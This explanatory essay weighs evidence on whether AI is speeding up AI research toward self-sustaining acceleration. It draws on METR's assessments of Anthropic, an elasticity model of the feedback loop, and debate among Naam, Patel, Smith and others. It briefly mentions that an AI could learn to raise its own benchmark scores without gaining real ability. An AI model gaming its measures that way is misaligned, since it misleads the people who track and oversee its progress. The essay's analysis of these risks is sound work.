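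Anthropic gave different estimates in public and in private. According to Brinsa, its public risk report in August said AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two times and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall effect was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

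METR (2026) had been harsher in May about Anthropic's February report, objecting that the company relied on a small and badly framed staff survey, counted a missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate a lot before AI had fully automated it. According to METR's later account, such an acceleration had happened by October.

### A straight line and a doubling

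On 20 November METR published a second set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026). It reports that models' time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

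The same progress can look linear on a capability index and exponential when measured by time horizon. Suppose an index stands at 100 and each doubling of the time horizon adds 6 points. If the doublings continue at their present rate, the figures are as follows.

| November | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 27 hours |
| 2027 | 120 | 270 hours, or about seven working weeks |
| 2028 | 140 | 2,700 hours, or over a working year |
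| 2029 | 160 | 27,000 hours, or about 13 working years |

As with life expectancy, the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Neither column shows explosive growth, which would bend the index upwards.

However, the doubling time has shrunk at least once. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an earlier update of the data, put growth at about 3-fold a year before 2024 and about 10-fold a year since. These rates correspond to doubling times of roughly seven months, which is METR's older figure, and 3.6 months. The ratio of the two doubling times is 1.9, the same as METR's estimate for Anthropic.

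The two measures agree less than they seem to, because their changes happened at different times. Time horizons began growing faster around 2024, at the start of the period that METR used as its slow baseline for Anthropic. If both measures closely tracked the same thing, the index should also have sped up then, or time horizons should have sped up again in late 2025. The measures probably respond to different abilities. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster growth in time horizons to developers putting more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that shift was complete. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

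A long time horizon can also overstate how useful a model is. A researcher who gives a model a 27-hour task at the limit of its ability gets a failure as often as a success. METR also found in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions by recent agents that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. METR's later report found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but according to its title, the models are becoming harder to measure.

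### How strong the loop would have to be

Naam, the sceptic whose guest post appeared five weeks before METR's assessment, accepts that AI helps to improve AI, and he expects progress that is "incredibly rapid" by the standards of almost any other technology. But he denies that this self-improvement loop will run away. He argues that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

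The word "sustain" has a precise sense here. METR (2026) complained in a July note that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback to research without humans. It preferred to ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". The note discusses the paper whose model Naam uses. In that paper, Wu (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the answer depends on multiplying *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. With invented figures, one trip round the loop might go like this:

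1. A model becomes 10 percent more capable, which helps as much as 5 percent more research staff would (an elasticity of 0.5).
2. With the same chips, 5 percent more staff produce 2.5 percent more research (0.5 again).
3. That research makes the next model 1.5 percent more capable (0.6).

The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.15. The first gain of 10 percent leads to another 1.5 percent, then about 0.2 percent, and the total never exceeds 12 percent. The loop would sustain itself if the product were 1, because every gain would then lead to another of the same size. It would have to be 6.7 times as strong to reach that point, which is within Naam's range of 5 to 10 (products of 0.2 to 0.1).

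Wu's own rough calculation from existing data also puts the loop below the threshold, though the loop appears to be getting stronger. The result depends on figures that nobody has measured well. Robinson (2026), in *RSI Simulator*, describes a web game built on such models, in which the player runs an AI company and tries to reach self-sustaining acceleration. Robinson warns that the models depend heavily on their inputs.

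Because the three links multiply, each would need to become only 1.7 to 2.2 times stronger to make up a factor of 5 to 10 together. They may well improve together, since a model that can take over a whole experiment raises the first elasticity and, if it chooses experiments better, also the second.

METR's figures allow a rough check on Naam's, though neither METR nor Naam makes it. Suppose that more staff and more chips would by themselves bring 100 points of progress a year, and the loop has a strength of 0.2. Those 100 points lead to 20 more, those 20 lead to 4 more, and so on, for a total of 125. AI contributes 25 of the 125, or 0.2, so in this model AI's share of all progress equals the strength of the loop. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and 80 percent of the increase came from AI, AI's share is 0.72 out of 1.9, or 0.38. The loop would have to be about 2.6 times as strong to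 sustain itself. METR's low and high values for the pace, 1.3 and 3, give strengths of 0.18 and 0.53.

So METR's evidence suggests a loop two to four times as strong as Naam thought, but still short of the threshold. The check assumes that progress has settled at its new pace. The 0.38 estimate would be too high if the faster pace came from a single improvement in research tools, which would speed up progress for a while without creating a lasting loop, and too low if much of the help that AI gave in 2026 has yet to show up in a finished model.

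### The sceptics' evidence for falling returns

Naam also doubts that the loop will cross the threshold later, though it could if it is getting stronger. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Returns diminish, so each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last. To keep speeding up, companies would have to spend exponentially more on computing and everything else. The overall rate of progress had also shown no sign of rising.

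METR's assessment has made the last of these out of date, at least at Anthropic. GovAI's figures weaken the first, since tasks that take a researcher days are not very short. But OpenAI's data, as the writer Theo Jaffee noted in November, still show AI failing to fully automate even some smaller tasks. The argument from diminishing returns is the strongest. Naam suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. If he is right, AI could do a growing share of the research without speeding up progress, so the headline automation figures would not be enough to show acceleration.

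In a follow-up post, Naam argued that large teams of AI agents achieve less than many people believe. GovAI is more optimistic, noting that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI and that copies of an automated researcher could add the equivalent of millions. Both could be right, because with the exponent of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden used for extra researchers, a workforce a thousand times as large speeds up progress only about eightfold. That speedup is small for a million agents, but it would still be four times METR's estimate for Anthropic.

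The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026) they compare that progress with its cost. According to Smith, they argue that spending on research has risen so much that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They then fit an economic model of self-improvement to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

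Garicano and Imas's conclusion is plausible, but rising cost per unit of progress does not show that returns are too low for an explosion. If a unit is a fixed number of points on a capability index, and each point stands for a percentage gain in what models can do, the next point should cost more even in a field heading for an explosion. Like Thorstad, they would need to show that costs rise faster than better models add to research capacity. Spending data from the past decade can't easily show this, because until about 2025 people did nearly all the research, and more capable models added little to the research workforce.

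### Whether AI research can be checked like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In a November essay that Smith quotes, Patel points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that one recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that where people can check answers and give an AI thousands of rounds of practice, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. In his view, AI research also has checkable answers, and it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, which today's models are good at. He therefore expects the same leap in AI research, with much wider consequences than in mathematics, because improvements in AI research improve AI in general.

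One commenter, who used these systems all day at work and saw nothing of the kind, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 could not be his video editor. But GPT-6, though narrow, is better than GPT-3 at practically everything. He expects that once AI is good at machine-learning research, it will make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so he is forecasting about six times the earlier pace, or three times the doubled pace that METR estimated.

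Cindy Wu raised a more technical objection on X. Before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that is worth improving and can't be gamed, and she thinks this is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answers that good measures already exist. During a model's basic training, developers track how well it predicts text they have held back, which is close to what they want to improve. They could also test how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that methods that succeed on one measure tend to be useful for other tasks. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at producing images.

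Video games are an awkward example for Patel, because by November leading models had nearly perfect scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and he still would not let one edit his videos. Those games are small, so a harder test might suit his argument better, but models can reach the top score on a measure that looks general before they have general ability. The economic model by Cheryl Wu, a different Wu from Patel's critic, allows for this by separating "narrow" capability, at the benchmarks AI researchers use, from "broad" capability at valuable work. An AI could become very good at raising its own benchmark scores without getting better at valuable work.

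Cindy Wu's objection was also about data, since someone has to build the exercises that models learn from. Patel replies with an experiment that he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because people filtered it better and learned to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this without being experts in any other subject, so an automated researcher could presumably do it too. This is a fair answer for basic training, but it is less convincing for the later stages, in which companies pay experts to demonstrate their work.

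Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest on how long testing takes. A computer can check a proof soon after an AI writes it, but an idea for a better model often needs a training run to test it, and ideas that work only at large scale need a large run. So even if AI research is as checkable as mathematics, it may give an AI far fewer rounds of practice per month. Patel says today's AIs already work about ten times as fast as people, but this speeds up only the rest of the work, not the training runs.

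### Smith's doubt about the question

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's guest post, has come to doubt that the AI safety debate should focus on an intelligence explosion. Almost every discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI development to prevent it. He had already argued in his introduction to Naam's post that an explosion matters less because AI is improving so fast that it will probably soon be far better than people at most things either way, and that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike".

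The table of time horizons supports him. If the doubling time stays constant, with no more feedback than already exists, models would complete year-long tasks with a 50% success rate by late 2028. A machine that can help somebody build a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether or not an intelligence explosion produced it. Naam, who denies that there will be an explosion, and Patel, who expects one, both forecast more change than most governments are preparing for.

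Smith's argument leaves out how much time people have to react. If dangerous abilities arrive one after another over fourteen years, regulators can learn from the early ones. If they all arrive in 2027, regulators may not get a chance to correct their first mistake. GovAI gives another reason why speed matters. When progress is slow, a company or country that is six months ahead has a small lead, but in an explosion those six months could be decisive, and rivals who expect this may take dangerous steps beforehand. Smith is right that slow progress isn't safe, but slow and explosive progress call for different preparations.

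### What a doubled pace could turn into

Suppose a company's models gained 10 index points in the year to October 2025 and 20 in the year after. The doubled pace may be a one-time gain, a lasting change, or the start of a much larger speedup.

| Year to October | One-time gain | Steady speed-up | Early explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2026 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2027 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
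| 2028 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

Data exist only for the first two rows, which are the same in every column. Each column has a plausible explanation. Coding agents may have let researchers clear a backlog of experiments that used to be too tedious, much as AI did with old problems in mathematics, and the pace would then fall back. AI might permanently raise productivity while harder problems absorb any further gains, which is the role Naam sees for better AI. Or each faster generation could shorten the wait for the next.

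Because of the newer internal models, METR considered a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. This is evidence against the first column, though it covers only a year so far. Choosing between the other two is harder. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz goes further, saying that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and the lack of an obstacle in the coming year is not evidence that the loop has passed the threshold.

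Another year of AECI scores might not settle it. METR's estimates for 2026 varied by a factor of 2.6 with the method of analysis, while the second and third columns differ only twofold in 2027. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, so its scores could level off even if its models kept improving faster. It would help more to measure other things alongside the scores, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics, several of which bear on the question:

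- **Headcount and computing power.** If the pace keeps rising while staff and research computing grow as before, feedback from AI is the likeliest cause. If it rises only as fast as the company spends more, Garicano and Imas are probably right.
- **Researchers' time.** People who spend more and more of the day waiting for training runs have reached the computing bottleneck, and smarter assistants will not get them past it.
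- **Controlled trials.** Giving some researchers AI and others none, at random, would separate the effect of AI from that of hiring, which METR had to estimate by judgement.
- **The division of spending between machines and people.** A company that is replacing researchers should spend a growing share of its budget on computing.

None of these gives *r* directly. Measuring it would require comparing a company's own estimates of algorithmic progress with the human and machine effort that produced it, over several generations of models. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them. The same measurements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 reflects something about Anthropic or about the index.

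Much of this data already exists inside the companies, which have a commercial reason to keep it private. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect it in confidence and publish only industry-wide totals, so that no company would reveal its methods to rivals. GovAI would also place auditors inside the companies permanently, instead of for eleven weeks.
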